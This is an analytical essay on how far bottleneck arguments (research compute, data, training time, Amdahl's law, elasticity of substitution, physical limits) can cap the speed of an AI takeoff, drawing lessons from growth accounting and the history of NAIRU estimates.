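# How far to trust bottleneck arguments about the speed of AI takeoff

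## What a bottleneck argument says about the speed of AI takeoff

AI takeoff is the period in which AI progress speeds up because AI does more and more of the work of improving AI. Some researchers think advances that would otherwise take years could arrive within months. Others expect a shortage of something, often computing power, to keep progress much closer to its past pace. A bottleneck argument is a claim that one scarce input will cap the speed of progress, however much the other inputs grow.

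### The feedback loop

The mathematician I. J. Good described the basic idea in 1965, writing that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) break the modern version into two steps. First, AI systems that can do research add to the research workforce, because a company can run many copies at once. Second, that workforce finds better algorithms, training data and code, which lead to AI systems that do research better or cost less to run. The same chips then support a larger and more capable workforce, and the cycle repeats. They estimate that once AI reaches expert level at roughly today's running costs, a single leading developer will have enough computing power for the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with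 the thousands such companies employ now.

AI could also improve chips, but more slowly. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Tom Davidson and co-authors, Forethought, 2025) compares the delays. Training a new leading model takes about three months. Factories take many months to turn a new chip technology into a usable stock of chips, and a new factory takes years to build. Most of the dispute therefore concerns software-only acceleration, in which AI progress speeds up through better software while the stock of chips stays fixed.

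The speed of AI takeoff matters because other things do not speed up with it. For example, Chan and colleagues point out that AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one person at a time. They also worry that people who do less of the research will have fewer chances to notice when something has gone wrong, and will eventually lose the skill to do so. Another of their concerns is that a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one. A faster takeoff would also bring benefits sooner, such as new medical treatments. The economics writer Noah Smith, in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), doubts that AI safety discussions should centre on the speed of takeoff.

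By late 2026, AI does much of the work of AI development, but people still direct it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's Claude models were writing more than 80% of its new code as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August, according to company figures that Chan and colleagues cite. People now mostly judge which problems to work on, which results to trust, and when to give up on an approach. OpenAI's GPT-6 also fails some research debugging tasks that experienced staff can finish in hours or days. Evaluators are having trouble keeping up with AI progress, according to the November report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. METR's *Independent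 Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace.

### The form of the argument

Bottleneck arguments on different subjects have the same structure: progress needs several inputs, and one of them cannot grow fast, so progress cannot be fast either, whatever happens to the others.

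The conclusion follows only if the other inputs cannot substitute for the scarce one, a premise people often leave unstated.

In a bakery with one oven, bakers and ovens are complements, because each is of little use without the other. Once the oven is full all day, a tenth baker adds almost no bread. Bakers and kneading machines are substitutes, because an extra baker can do the machine's work. Many pairs of inputs fall somewhere between these cases. Even with the oven full, more staff could cut the idle minutes between batches or shape loaves that pack more tightly, which would yield somewhat more bread, but not ten times more. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution (σ). The scarce input sets a ceiling on output if σ is below 1, but not if it is above 1.

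In AI research, the bakers correspond to cognitive labour, the thinking that people or AI systems do. The oven corresponds to research compute, the computing power that a laboratory uses for experiments. Takeoff would enormously increase cognitive labour but leave research compute about the same for some time. So the disagreement is over how far better thinking can make up for a fixed number of chips, by choosing more informative experiments, running them at smaller scale, or catching a mistake before it wastes a week of machine time.

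People who make bottleneck arguments often add the words "in principle", as in "in principle, even a perfect researcher has to wait for the experiment to finish". The phrase is a sign that the conclusion comes from the structure of the problem, without a measurement of how high the cap is or a date when progress will reach it. The conclusion can be true whether the cap is twice today's pace of progress or a thousand times, and whether anyone reaches it in 2027 or in 2050.

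### The proposed limits

Chan and colleagues list four frictions that slow the loop: diminishing returns to research, the need for compute and data, tasks that resist automation, and processes that simply take time. Compute and data raise different problems, so it helps to treat them separately.

*Research compute* may be a bottleneck because ideas about training AI need testing, and testing uses chips. If useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, a fixed stock of chips can run fewer and fewer experiments. Chan and colleagues think, based on limited data, that software-only acceleration could not become explosive in that case, but they do not know whether experiments have to grow that way. Chips also depend on factories and power grids, which Anthropic lists among the constraints that could end the current trend, though it thinks they are unlikely to do so.

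The *data* used to train language models has mostly been text that people wrote, and the supply of internet text is on track to grow too slowly to sustain even the present rate of progress past 2028. In mathematics and programming, developers have partly got around this by letting models practise on problems whose answers a computer can check. It is less clear what they would do in biology, where checking an answer may require a slow and expensive laboratory experiment.

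*Training time* is another bottleneck. A large training run can take three months or more, and a model has to exist before a successor can start improving on it. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord calls the time needed to go once around the loop the generation time. He shows that growth cannot approach infinity at a finite date unless this time shrinks rapidly towards zero. Growth can still be faster than exponential without that, so his result rules out the most extreme curve but allows some very steep ones.

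Tasks that only people can do would set the pace once AI had sped up everything else. Code review is a likely early case. If Claude writes code faster than Anthropic's engineers can read it, their reading speed limits how fast the work can go, at least as long as the company requires a person to read the code.

Finally, *ideas get harder to find*. In computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, keeping up the same rate of progress has taken more and more researchers, because the easy discoveries were made first. This limit differs a little from the others because no input runs short, but each advance takes more research than the last. Researchers working side by side also duplicate one another's efforts or have to wait for one another's results. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* treats this as a ceiling on how well research inputs can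 work in parallel, and adds that better technology can raise the ceiling. The speed at which the ceiling rises therefore matters as much as its current level.

### Who expects what

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert made one of the better-known cases against a fast takeoff in March 2026, in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*. He accepts that AI is already speeding up its own development, and expects 2026 to feel like a huge step, but thinks friction will cancel much of the gain and leave progress "more linear than exponential". He gives three reasons. First, AI agents are good at improving a single score, but building a leading model means balancing many measures at once. Second, each extra agent helps less. A researcher gains a lot from three or four, few people can make use of thirty or forty, and hardly anyone could think up three hundred tasks a day. Copies of similar models also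 tend to propose similar solutions. Third, people will still decide who gets billions of dollars' worth of chips, though Lambert thinks this is a fairly minor constraint.

Lambert supports his point about many agents with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer architecture. Under this law, the part of a job that workers cannot divide among themselves limits how much faster the whole job can go. The arithmetic is correct, but the limit depends entirely on the size of that part. If it is a tenth of the work, the greatest possible speedup is tenfold, and if it is a hundredth, the limit rises to a hundredfold, which most people would call a fast takeoff. Lambert does not estimate the size of that part, so his essay makes a much stronger case that a limit exists than that the limit is low.

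Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger than current data suggest just to sustain itself, let alone run away. Smith summarizes Naam's reasons: AI can so far automate only short stretches of the research process; each gain in capability produces a smaller speedup than the last; accelerating progress takes exponentially more compute and money; and there is no sign yet that progress has accelerated. Within six weeks, METR published an assessment of Anthropic that cast doubt on the last of these. That doesn't discredit Naam's method, because people can notice when a claim with a figure in it turns out to be wrong. Naam also says openly that he could be wrong, that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and that the field needs better data.

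On the other side, Davidson and his co-authors think it about 50% likely that the software loop would keep accelerating by itself once AI had taken over all the research. Their estimate depends on how many times AI software doubles in quality for each doubling of cognitive labour. If that number is above one, each round of improvement comes faster than the last, and if it is below one, the process fades. Their central estimate is 1.2, but the range runs from 0.4 to 3.6, so the process could fade quickly or accelerate sharply. They also leave out human obstacles such as regulation, which would lower their overall probability.

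Chan and colleagues use much the same measure, which they call returns to research effort (r), and cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed at those levels and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. People who make bottleneck arguments reject the second condition, so a high r cannot settle the dispute. The two works are also not fully independent evidence, since Davidson is an author of both.

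The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whose case Smith also describes, relies on analogy instead. In mathematics, AI went from unreliable addition to solving famous open problems within a few years, and Patel expects the same in AI research because a machine can check the results there too. This seems plausible for the thinking part of the work. But checking a proof takes little compute, while checking a new training method may take a great many chips, and the analogy is not much help in judging how much that difference matters.

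### How high is the cap?

The complaint that bottleneck arguments lack numbers is older than most of this exchange. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) reviewed the case for and against "explosive" economic growth, meaning output growth of more than 30% a year. They studied the whole economy rather than AI research, but their reasoning applies to both. Many of the objections they examined identified a real constraint but included no estimate of how much growth it would permit. They agreed that some constraint must eventually stop growth, but it would prevent the explosion only if it took effect soon enough.

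They tried the exercise on energy and land. The sunlight that reaches the Earth carries about a thousand times as much energy as humanity uses, and towns and cities cover around 1.5 million of the planet's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. These limits still leave room for the economy to grow about a hundredfold. By their estimate, that is enough for explosive growth if the move to full automation takes twenty years or less. The fact that land is finite therefore doesn't show that explosive growth is impossible.

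An objection can be right even if nobody has quantified it, and Erdil and Besiroglu allow for that. From the history of growth, they estimate a roughly 40% chance that some new bottleneck would appear before growth sped up tenfold. They then argue that the true chance is lower, judge it "unlikely" that such a bottleneck would block explosive growth, and warn against high confidence in either direction. Part of their own case also depends on how much computation it takes to match a human brain. Explosive growth looks feasible at the hardware prices of the time under their preferred estimate, but unlikely under one ten times higher, which they also take from the published range.

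To judge a bottleneck argument, a reader therefore needs to know which of its statements are true by definition and which depend on a number estimated from past data. The reader also needs to know how well such estimates have served before. Economists have spent decades estimating how low unemployment can go, and how much an economy can produce, before inflation rises. Some of those limits moved, while limits in other fields held firm, so a fair count has to include both. Another question is how long people take to get around a limit once they have a strong reason to. Compute, data, training time, human tasks and harder ideas all place caps on AI research, and the reader can use those answers to judge how high and how near the caps are. The remaining questions are whether the measurements of AI progress so far agree, and what forecast, with a size, a date and a probability, the argument supports.

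## Separating what is true by definition from what has been estimated

The first step in judging a bottleneck argument is to list its premises and ask what observation could contradict each one. There are four kinds of premises. An identity is an equation that is true by definition, so no observation could contradict it. A physical or logical bound is a limit that follows from a law of nature or a mathematical proof. A theorem that holds under assumptions is certain as a deduction, but its assumptions may not fit the world. An estimated parameter is a number inferred from past data with a model, and it can be wrong or change.

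The table sets out a simple version of the argument from research compute. Its conclusion is that AI can at most double the pace of AI research while the stock of chips stays fixed.

| Premise | Kind | What could contradict it? |
|---|---|---|
| The pace of progress equals research compute multiplied by progress per unit of research compute. | Identity | Nothing |
| A chip that erases information must spend a minimum amount of energy on each bit. | Physical bound | A measured erasure that took less energy, which would overturn accepted physics |
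| If σ is constant and below 1, output has a ceiling however much cognitive labour grows. | Theorem under assumptions | Nothing could contradict the deduction, but evidence could show that σ is not constant |
| In AI research σ is 0.5, and the two inputs count equally. | Estimated parameter | New data, a better model, or a change in how laboratories work |

The figure "double" comes only from the estimate of σ. Without that estimate, the argument shows only that a ceiling exists if σ is below 1, not how high it is. A numerical cap nearly always depends on an estimate. An identity holds whatever the numbers are, a theorem needs numbers from elsewhere, and a law of physics gives a limit in joules or metres that someone still has to convert into research progress.

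Estimates can still be useful, and some are very good. But a reader who has just agreed to three statements that are true by definition may accept the fourth, which is an estimate, as if it were true by definition too.

### Growth accounting

An economy's output equals hours worked multiplied by output per hour. This is true by definition, because economists calculate output per hour by dividing output by hours. The growth rates of hours and output per hour therefore add up to almost exactly the growth rate of output. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), American businesses outside farming raised their output at an annual rate of 5.4% in the third quarter of 2025 and their hours at 0.5%, so output per hour grew by 4.9%. The Bureau later revised hours down and left output unchanged, which raised growth in output per hour to 5.2%, but the equation still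 held, as it would after any revision.

Knowing the identity did not help anyone predict those figures. Economists polled by Reuters had expected output per hour to grow by 3.0% that quarter, according to The Standard's *US third quarter productivity rises at fastest pace in two years*. The strong quarter was also a poor guide to the following year, when output per hour rose by only 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

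Any figure for the future growth of hours or of output per hour is a forecast, and people who accept the same identity can disagree widely about it. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) reports that published forecasts of what AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1% to 30%, and traces the gap to three assumptions.

Bottleneck arguments can rely on identities, which are true by definition. For example, if the stock of chips is fixed, any speedup in AI research has to come from getting more progress out of each hour of chip time. This is useful because it narrows the question to how much more progress researchers can get from an hour. But the identity holds whether they learn to get twice as much or a hundred times as much. Some arguments go straight from "all the improvement would have to come from better use of chips" to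 "so the improvement will be small". That conclusion needs evidence about how well laboratories use their chips now, which the identity doesn't provide.

### Amdahl's law and Gustafson's reply

Amdahl's law, which Lambert used to argue that extra AI agents help less and less, has a short formula:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

Here p is the share of a job that workers can divide among themselves, N is the number of workers, and S is how many times as fast the whole job goes. Suppose a job takes one worker 100 hours, of which 95 are divisible. Ten workers need 5 hours for the indivisible part and 9.5 for the rest, so they finish 6.9 times as fast. A hundred workers finish 16.8 times as fast, and a thousand 19.6 times. Adding workers doesn't shorten the 5 indivisible hours, so S cannot exceed 20.

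Given p, this is arithmetic, but p has to be measured, and the original argument depended heavily on such a measurement. Amdahl, then a computer designer at IBM, argued against building computers out of many processors (Amdahl 1967). His paper contains no equations. He reported that "housekeeping", the work of managing data, made up 40% of the instructions that computers executed in production runs, and that this share had barely changed in ten years. The housekeeping seemed to be serial, meaning that its steps had to follow one another. Amdahl thought that specialised machines might halve the share but would almost certainly not cut it to a third of its size. Those two cases leave about 20% and 13% of the work serial, so he put the cap at five to seven times the speed of a single processor.

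By the mid-1980s companies were selling machines with hundreds of processors, and many people doubted that practical programs could make use of them. Alan Karp, also of IBM, offered $100 to anyone who could make a practical program run more than 200 times faster on a parallel computer. Denning (1988) points out in *Speeding Up Parallel Processing* that a limit of 200 amounts to assuming that at least half a percent of any practical program is serial.

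Three researchers at Sandia National Laboratories won the money with a machine of 1,024 processors. *Development of Parallel Methods for a 1024-Processor Hypercube* (Gustafson, Montry and Benner, 1988) describes their programs, which simulated waves, an unstable fluid and a beam under load. With the size of each problem held fixed, the full machine ran 502 to 637 times as fast as one processor. The team had cut the serial share to between 0.06% and 0.1%, partly by sending messages in batches and by having processors relay messages meant for the whole machine to their neighbours. When the team let the problems grow along with the machine, the speedup rose to between 1,009 and 1,020, close to the maximum of 1,024.

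Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, explains why growing problems made such a difference. People who get a bigger computer usually use it to simulate the beam or the fluid in finer detail, rather than to run the old problem faster. Loading the program takes about as long as before, while the divisible work grows with the machine. For example, Amdahl's law caps the speedup at a hundredfold for a job with one minute of loading and 99 minutes of calculation. If the user asks for a thousand times as much calculation, loading still takes one minute, but the job now totals 99,001 minutes, so the cap rises to 99,001.

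Newspapers reported that Sandia had disproved a basic law of computing, but its results were consistent with Amdahl's law and changed only the value of one parameter, the serial fraction. Denning replied that both ways of measuring speedup follow from Amdahl's law, under different assumptions about how problem size relates to the number of processors. Shi (1996), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law*, goes further and argues that the two laws are identical.

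The Sandia results count only partly against Amdahl, because he had measured the ordinary workloads of the 1960s and the Sandia problems were unusually easy to divide. Each point in the simulation needed data only from the points next to it, and Denning did not expect the result to extend to every scientific problem. Gustafson's reply also applies less directly to AI takeoff, because running a simulation a thousand times larger in the same time doesn't show that the original simulation could run a thousand times faster. If the question is how soon AI research will reach a given advance, the size of the problem is fixed, so the relevant Sandia results are the fixed-size speedups of 502 to 637. Those are still around a hundred times Amdahl's cap, though on different programs.

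Anyone who uses Amdahl's law to argue for a slow takeoff needs a precise measurement of the share of AI research that can't be done in parallel, and that share may change. Amdahl favoured single-processor designs, and he wrote that it is hard to foresee how engineers will overcome the bottlenecks in them, but that so far they always had. He was less hopeful about reducing the share of computing spent on data management housekeeping.

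### The CES production function and its ceiling

In Amdahl's law, nothing can take the place of the slow part. In AI research, better thinking can make up for some missing chips, so the model needs room for partial substitution. Economists usually use the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function, which combines two inputs into one output:

Y = (αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

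For AI research, K is research compute, L is cognitive labour, and Y is research input, the combined effort they produce. The share parameter α, between 0 and 1, sets the weight on compute. If K and L both start at 1, so does Y.

If compute is held at 1 while cognitive labour grows without limit, the result depends on σ. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so the labour term shrinks towards zero and research input approaches a ceiling of α^(1/ρ). With equal shares, α is one half and the ceiling is 2^(σ/(1−σ)). When σ is above 1, ρ is positive, so the labour term keeps growing and there is no ceiling. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^α × L^(1−α), which also has no ceiling, although each doubling of cognitive labour less than doubles research input.

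| σ | Ceiling, equal shares | Ceiling, compute's share one quarter | Research input with 1,000 times the cognitive labour, equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.35 | 1.8 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 2.0 |
| 0.6 | 2.8 | 8 | 2.8 |
| 0.7 | 5 | 25 | 4.5 |
| 0.8 | 16 | 256 | 8.3 |
| 0.9 | 512 | 262,144 | 17 |

If σ is below 1, there is a ceiling, but the claim that σ is below 1 is itself an estimate. The height of the ceiling depends on the exact value of σ, and a small error matters much more when σ is high. Raising σ from 0.3 to 0.4 moves the ceiling from 1.35 to 1.6, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 moves the ceiling from 16 to 512. Few economists would claim to know σ to within 0.1. The share also matters a great deal, and people who quote a ceiling often assume a share of one half.

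Research input can also remain far below a high ceiling even after a large increase in cognitive labour. The ceiling at σ = 0.9 is 32 times the ceiling at σ = 0.8, but with a thousand times today's cognitive labour, research input is only about twice as high. For the early part of an AI takeoff, the last column of the table is a better guide than the ceilings.

In the row for σ = 0.5, the formula simplifies to Y = 1/(α + (1 − α)/L), which is Amdahl's law with compute's share in place of the indivisible share of the work. Anyone who applies Amdahl's law to research in this way is assuming that σ is 0.5, probably without noticing.

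Real estimates of σ span the whole table. In *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2021) collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies of how easily capital, such as machines and buildings, replaces labour. The average was 0.9. Researchers are more likely to publish large, statistically significant results than small or uncertain ones, and correcting for this bias lowered the average to 0.5. When Gechert and colleagues also gave more weight to the methods they consider best, it fell to 0.3, with a 95% confidence interval that extends up to 0.6. With equal shares, the averages of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3 imply ceilings of 512, 2 and 1.35. Depending on the statistical treatment, the same evidence can therefore support a ceiling too high to matter much or one low enough to nearly rule out acceleration. The more careful treatment favours the low ceilings, which supports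 the case for a slow takeoff if AI laboratories resemble the businesses in the data.

The economists' estimates of σ may not apply to an AI takeoff. In the data they usually use, the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, according to Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), while AI takeoff could multiply cognitive labour by many thousands. The constant elasticity of substitution formula assumes that σ stays the same over that whole range, which nobody has tested. Forethought instead asks how much faster AI software would improve if laboratories suddenly had trillions of superintelligent researchers but only today's chips. It considers any answer below ten times implausible, and concludes that σ most likely lies between about 0.83 and 1. This estimate is specific to AI, but it rests on judgement and conversations with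 AI researchers, whereas the economists' estimates rest on data. The few estimates that use data from AI laboratories fall on both sides of 1.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) build the CES formula into a model of software-only acceleration. Their result is a theorem that holds under the model's assumptions. In the model, better algorithms let a laboratory run more AI researchers on the same chips. How fast algorithms improve depends on research input and two parameters, φ and λ. φ is above 1 if each proportional improvement makes the next one easier to find, and below 1 if it makes the next one harder. λ is at most 1 and accounts for the waste when many researchers work at once.

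If σ is above 1, growth becomes explosive whenever φ + λ is greater than 1, which is the same condition as returns to research effort (r) above 1. If σ is below 1, research input has a ceiling, and growth becomes explosive only if φ alone is greater than 1. But if φ were greater than 1, a fixed team of human researchers would have produced an explosion even without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. So within the model, a σ below 1 all but rules out explosive growth.

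That is a strong result, but "explosive" here means growth whose rate keeps rising without limit, and a takeoff can be very fast without meeting that definition. At σ = 0.8 with equal shares, research input could rise almost sixteenfold before levelling off. In the model, this would make progress up to 16 times faster if λ is 1, and up to four times faster if λ is one half. Showing that growth won't be explosive therefore doesn't rule out a sixteenfold speedup. Ruling that out requires the values of σ, α and λ.

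### Physical and logical bounds

Some limits are fixed, however intelligent the researchers are. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 2.85 × 10⁻²¹ joules. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014) reports that experiments confirmed the principle in 2012. Such a limit's effect on the speed of takeoff depends on how far away it is, which can't be worked out from physics alone.

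In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) calculate a limit on the energy efficiency of chips. Landauer's principle allows about 3 × 10²⁰ bit erasures per joule. They then make an assumption about chip design, that one operation on 8-bit numbers involves about ten erasures, which gives a limit of 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Chips at the time performed roughly 10¹³, so efficiency could improve about three millionfold. The limit applies only to computers that erase information. Reversible computers, which keep enough information to run each step backwards, could in theory use less energy, but the experimental versions Markov reviewed did not work at a useful scale.

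A much closer limit applies to the kind of chip in use today. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimate this limit at about 207 times the energy efficiency of Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of the time. Their calculation includes a formula, which they call an identity, for the energy used to charge a chip's wires. It multiplies the wires' capacitance per unit of length, their average length, their number and the square of the voltage. The formula is true by definition, but its inputs have to be estimated. The paper gives them ranges, such as 30 to 3,000 wires per operation and 0.1 to 0.6 volts, and the most and least favourable combinations differ by a factor of more than 500,000. Even after the possibilities are weighted by how likely they are, a typical error is a factor of five either way, so the limit could easily be 40 or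 1,000 times the H100's efficiency.

When progress will reach a bound is a separate estimate. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) projected that chips would reach Landauer's limit within 15 to 60 years if efficiency kept doubling every 1.57 years, as it had up to 2009. Ho and colleagues cite evidence that each doubling has taken about 2.7 years since 2000. A three-millionfold improvement would take 34 years at the faster rate and 58 at the slower one.

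People also mistake what a bound covers. Chipmakers print circuits with light, and a formula for diffraction gives the smallest spot that a lens can focus. With the lasers they were using, the formula seemed to rule out features smaller than about 69 nanometres. Chipmakers used the same lasers for the 45- to 22-nanometre generations of chips, and later for the 14-nanometre generation. They distorted the stencils so that the blurred image came out in the right shape. The light still blurred as the formula predicts, but the formula describes a single spot rather than the pattern they needed to print. Markov concludes that getting around a limit usually starts with understanding its assumptions.

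Logical bounds leave similar gaps. Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether that program will ever stop running. The proof covers the worst case, which most work doesn't involve. Markov points out that software developers answer the same question for particular programs whenever they review one another's code.

On the other hand, progress can stop well before it reaches a distant bound. Two calculations from basic physics gave Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, another 150 and 600 years. The semiconductor industry's estimate, which took engineering and costs into account, was 10 to 20 years. Even the industry has been too optimistic, once forecasting 10-gigahertz processors for a time when real ones turned out to run at 3 to 4. Some physical bounds are also already close. A signal can no longer cross a whole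 modern processor chip within one tick of its clock.

In software-only acceleration the chips don't change, so the relevant limit is how far software can improve. Davidson and colleagues estimate that limit at about 13 orders of magnitude, or ten-trillionfold. Most of that comes from algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little training compute is needed to reach a given level of capability. They start from an estimate that the brain performs about 10²⁴ operations over a lifetime of learning. Before GPT-6 existed, they guessed that training it would take 10²⁹ operations, and they assumed that each would be about as useful as one of the brain's. The model would therefore be five orders of magnitude less efficient at learning than the brain. They add another 4 to 12 orders of magnitude because people spend little of their lives in focused study and because evolution had to fit brains to the needs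 of a living body. The total is 9 to 17, with a midpoint of 13.

That calculation is explicitly rough and uses no law of physics. But even if the low end of its range were a thousand times too high, there would still be room for a millionfold improvement. So the ultimate limits of software do little to support the case for a slow takeoff. They do little to support a fast one either because, as Davidson and colleagues allow, diminishing returns or regulation could slow progress long before software reached those limits.

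## The NAIRU, an estimated floor under unemployment that moved

Bottleneck arguments about AI are too recent to have much of a track record, but economists have estimated a similar kind of limit since the 1970s. The NAIRU, or non-accelerating inflation rate of unemployment, is the unemployment rate at which they estimate that inflation will stay steady. If unemployment stays below that rate, inflation should keep rising. Like a cap on the pace of AI research, the NAIRU combines a theory of why there must be a limit with an estimate of that limit from past data, and the theory has held up much better than the estimate.

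### Why there should be a floor

In the 1960s many economists believed that a government could keep unemployment permanently lower by accepting somewhat higher inflation. They relied on the Phillips curve, named after A. W. Phillips, who had found in 1958 that British wages rose faster when unemployment was low. Edmund Phelps argued in 1967 that this trade-off could not last. Milton Friedman made the best-known version of the argument that December, in a lecture to the American Economic Association.

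Friedman (1968), in *The Role of Monetary Policy*, imagines a central bank that wants unemployment at 3% when the "natural" rate, set by the structure of the labour market, is higher. The bank increases the supply of money faster, and people spend more. Businesses and workers have agreed wages expecting stable prices, so at first businesses mostly respond by hiring and producing more. Prices then start to rise ahead of wages. This makes labour cheaper for employers, while workers still think their pay has improved because they judge it by the old prices. Once workers notice that prices have risen, they ask for higher wages, the reason for the extra hiring disappears, and unemployment goes back up. The bank can hold it at 3% only by producing more inflation than people expect, and then more again once they expect that.

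The floor is therefore the lowest unemployment rate an economy can sustain. Unemployment can stay below it for some time, and Friedman guessed that the first effects would last two to five years.

Events soon supported the theory. Cochrane (2018) recounts in *Friedman 1968 at 50* that the United States first had rising inflation and then, after 1970, rising inflation and unemployment together. Friedman's theory could explain that combination, unlike a stable trade-off between the two. By the late 1970s, economists had good reason to trust the idea of a natural rate.

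Friedman did not offer a number, however. He wrote that the central bank "cannot know what the 'natural' rate is", that economists had no accurate way to estimate it, and that it would change from time to time. He thought minimum wages and strong unions would raise it, and better information about job vacancies would lower it. He advised the central bank to stop aiming at any unemployment rate and let the money supply grow at a steady pace. The term NAIRU came into use only in the 1970s, according to Ball and Mankiw (2002). Other economists turned the idea into a figure that a central bank could use.

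Part of what people say about the NAIRU is close to true by definition. If it is the unemployment rate at which inflation holds steady, and lower unemployment pushes inflation up, then inflation must rise whenever unemployment is below it. But nobody can act on that without a value for the NAIRU, which has to be estimated.

### How economists calculate it

The simplest method is to fit a straight line through past data:

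Δπ = a − b·u

Here Δπ is the change in inflation from one year to the next, u is the unemployment rate, and a and b are the values that fit the data best. Inflation is steady (Δπ = 0) when u equals a/b, and that ratio is the NAIRU. If a is 1.5, the NAIRU is 6% when b is 0.25 and 5% when b is 0.30, so a change of only 0.05 in the slope b moves the floor by a full percentage point.

In a real calculation a and b do not vary independently, because a fitted line always passes through the average of the data. This makes it possible to write the same ratio in another way:

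NAIRU = average unemployment + (average change in inflation) / b

The second form shows why a flat line makes the NAIRU hard to estimate. Suppose a series of poor harvests has added 0.2 points a year to the average change in inflation. The calculation divides that error by the slope, b, so the estimated NAIRU is off by about half a point if b is 0.44 and by two points if b is 0.1. When inflation barely responds to unemployment, a slight shift of the line up or down moves the point where it crosses zero a long way.

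When inflation ends a period about where it began, the last term nearly vanishes, and the estimated NAIRU is roughly the average unemployment rate of the period. Staiger, Stock and Watson (1997), in *The NAIRU, Unemployment and Monetary Policy*, fitted this line to American data for 1962 to 1995 and got Δπ = 2.73 − 0.44u, which gives a NAIRU of 6.2%. American unemployment also averaged about 6.2% over those years. So the "floor" was near the middle of the unemployment rates that had already occurred, and the calculation didn't measure how low unemployment could go under better conditions.

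### The missing margin of error

Economists published estimates of the NAIRU for years with almost no indication of how precise they were. When Staiger, Stock and Watson (1997) wrote *How Precise Are Estimates of the Natural Rate of Unemployment?*, they knew of only two papers that gave margins of error. Both were from 1995, and one was partly their own work.

They used American consumer prices and unemployment from 1955 to 1994. Their equation included a year's worth of past unemployment and past changes in inflation, and allowed for President Nixon's price controls and for jumps in food and energy prices. To find the margin of error, they tested candidate values of the NAIRU and formed the 95% confidence interval from those consistent with the data. The monthly data, for example, were consistent with a NAIRU of 7% but not 10%.

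Quarterly data gave a NAIRU estimate of 6.2% for 1990, with an interval from 5.1% to 7.7%. Monthly data gave the same estimate and a wider interval, from 4.7% to 8.3%. When Staiger and colleagues let the NAIRU jump at two dates, they estimated it at 8.8% in early 1980, with an interval from 7.2% to 12.8%.

A simple count from the same data shows why the intervals are so wide. Inflation rose after eight of the thirteen years when unemployment was between 5% and 6%, and after three of the six years when unemployment was between 6% and 7%. If the floor were a sharp line somewhere in that range, the difference between the two groups should be much clearer.

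Their other paper used newer data and eight measures of inflation. The narrowest interval for 1994 was 4.8% to 6.6%, and a broad measure of prices gave 4.3% to 7.3%. Staiger and colleagues considered even these too narrow, since they leave out the chance that the NAIRU drifts unpredictably. The Congressional Budget Office estimated the NAIRU at 5.8%, the President's Council of Economic Advisers at 5.7%, and Gordon (1997), in *The Time-Varying NAIRU and its Implications for Economic Policy*, at 5.6%. Their agreement to within 0.2 points doesn't show that the estimates were precise, because all three drew on the same few decades of American history and would tend to share the same error.

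Staiger and colleagues then asked whether the exact NAIRU mattered for forecasting. They simulated three forecasters who used the same equation but assumed NAIRUs of 4.5%, 5.5% and 6.5%. Each predicted inflation a year ahead for every quarter from 1984 to 1994. The forecasts were almost equally accurate. Assuming 5.5% improved some of them, but only by about a tenth of a typical error. The data could hardly distinguish NAIRUs two points apart, yet economists were arguing over half a point.

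### The 1990s and the 2010s

Unemployment soon fell well below the mid-1990s estimates, which provided a good test of them. It averaged 4.9% in 1997 and 4.0% in 2000, and the 2000 figure was below the entire 4.3% to 7.3% interval. With a NAIRU of 5.7% and a slope of 0.44, the simple line predicts that inflation should have risen by about 2.3 points between 1997 and 2001. By the same broad measure of prices, it rose by about half a point.

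*Monetary Policy in a Changing Economy* (Powell, 2018), a speech by Jerome Powell, chairman of the Federal Reserve from 2018 to 2026, describes how the American central bank responded at the time. In mid-1996, unemployment was already below officials' estimate of the natural rate, and support was building for higher interest rates to prevent inflation. Alan Greenspan, the chairman in 1996, suspected that faster productivity growth had changed the economy, and persuaded colleagues to wait for clearer signs of inflation. They raised rates only once between mid-1996 and late 1998, and unemployment and inflation both kept falling. Powell said that, with hindsight, there had still been slack in the labour market in 1996 and early 1997.

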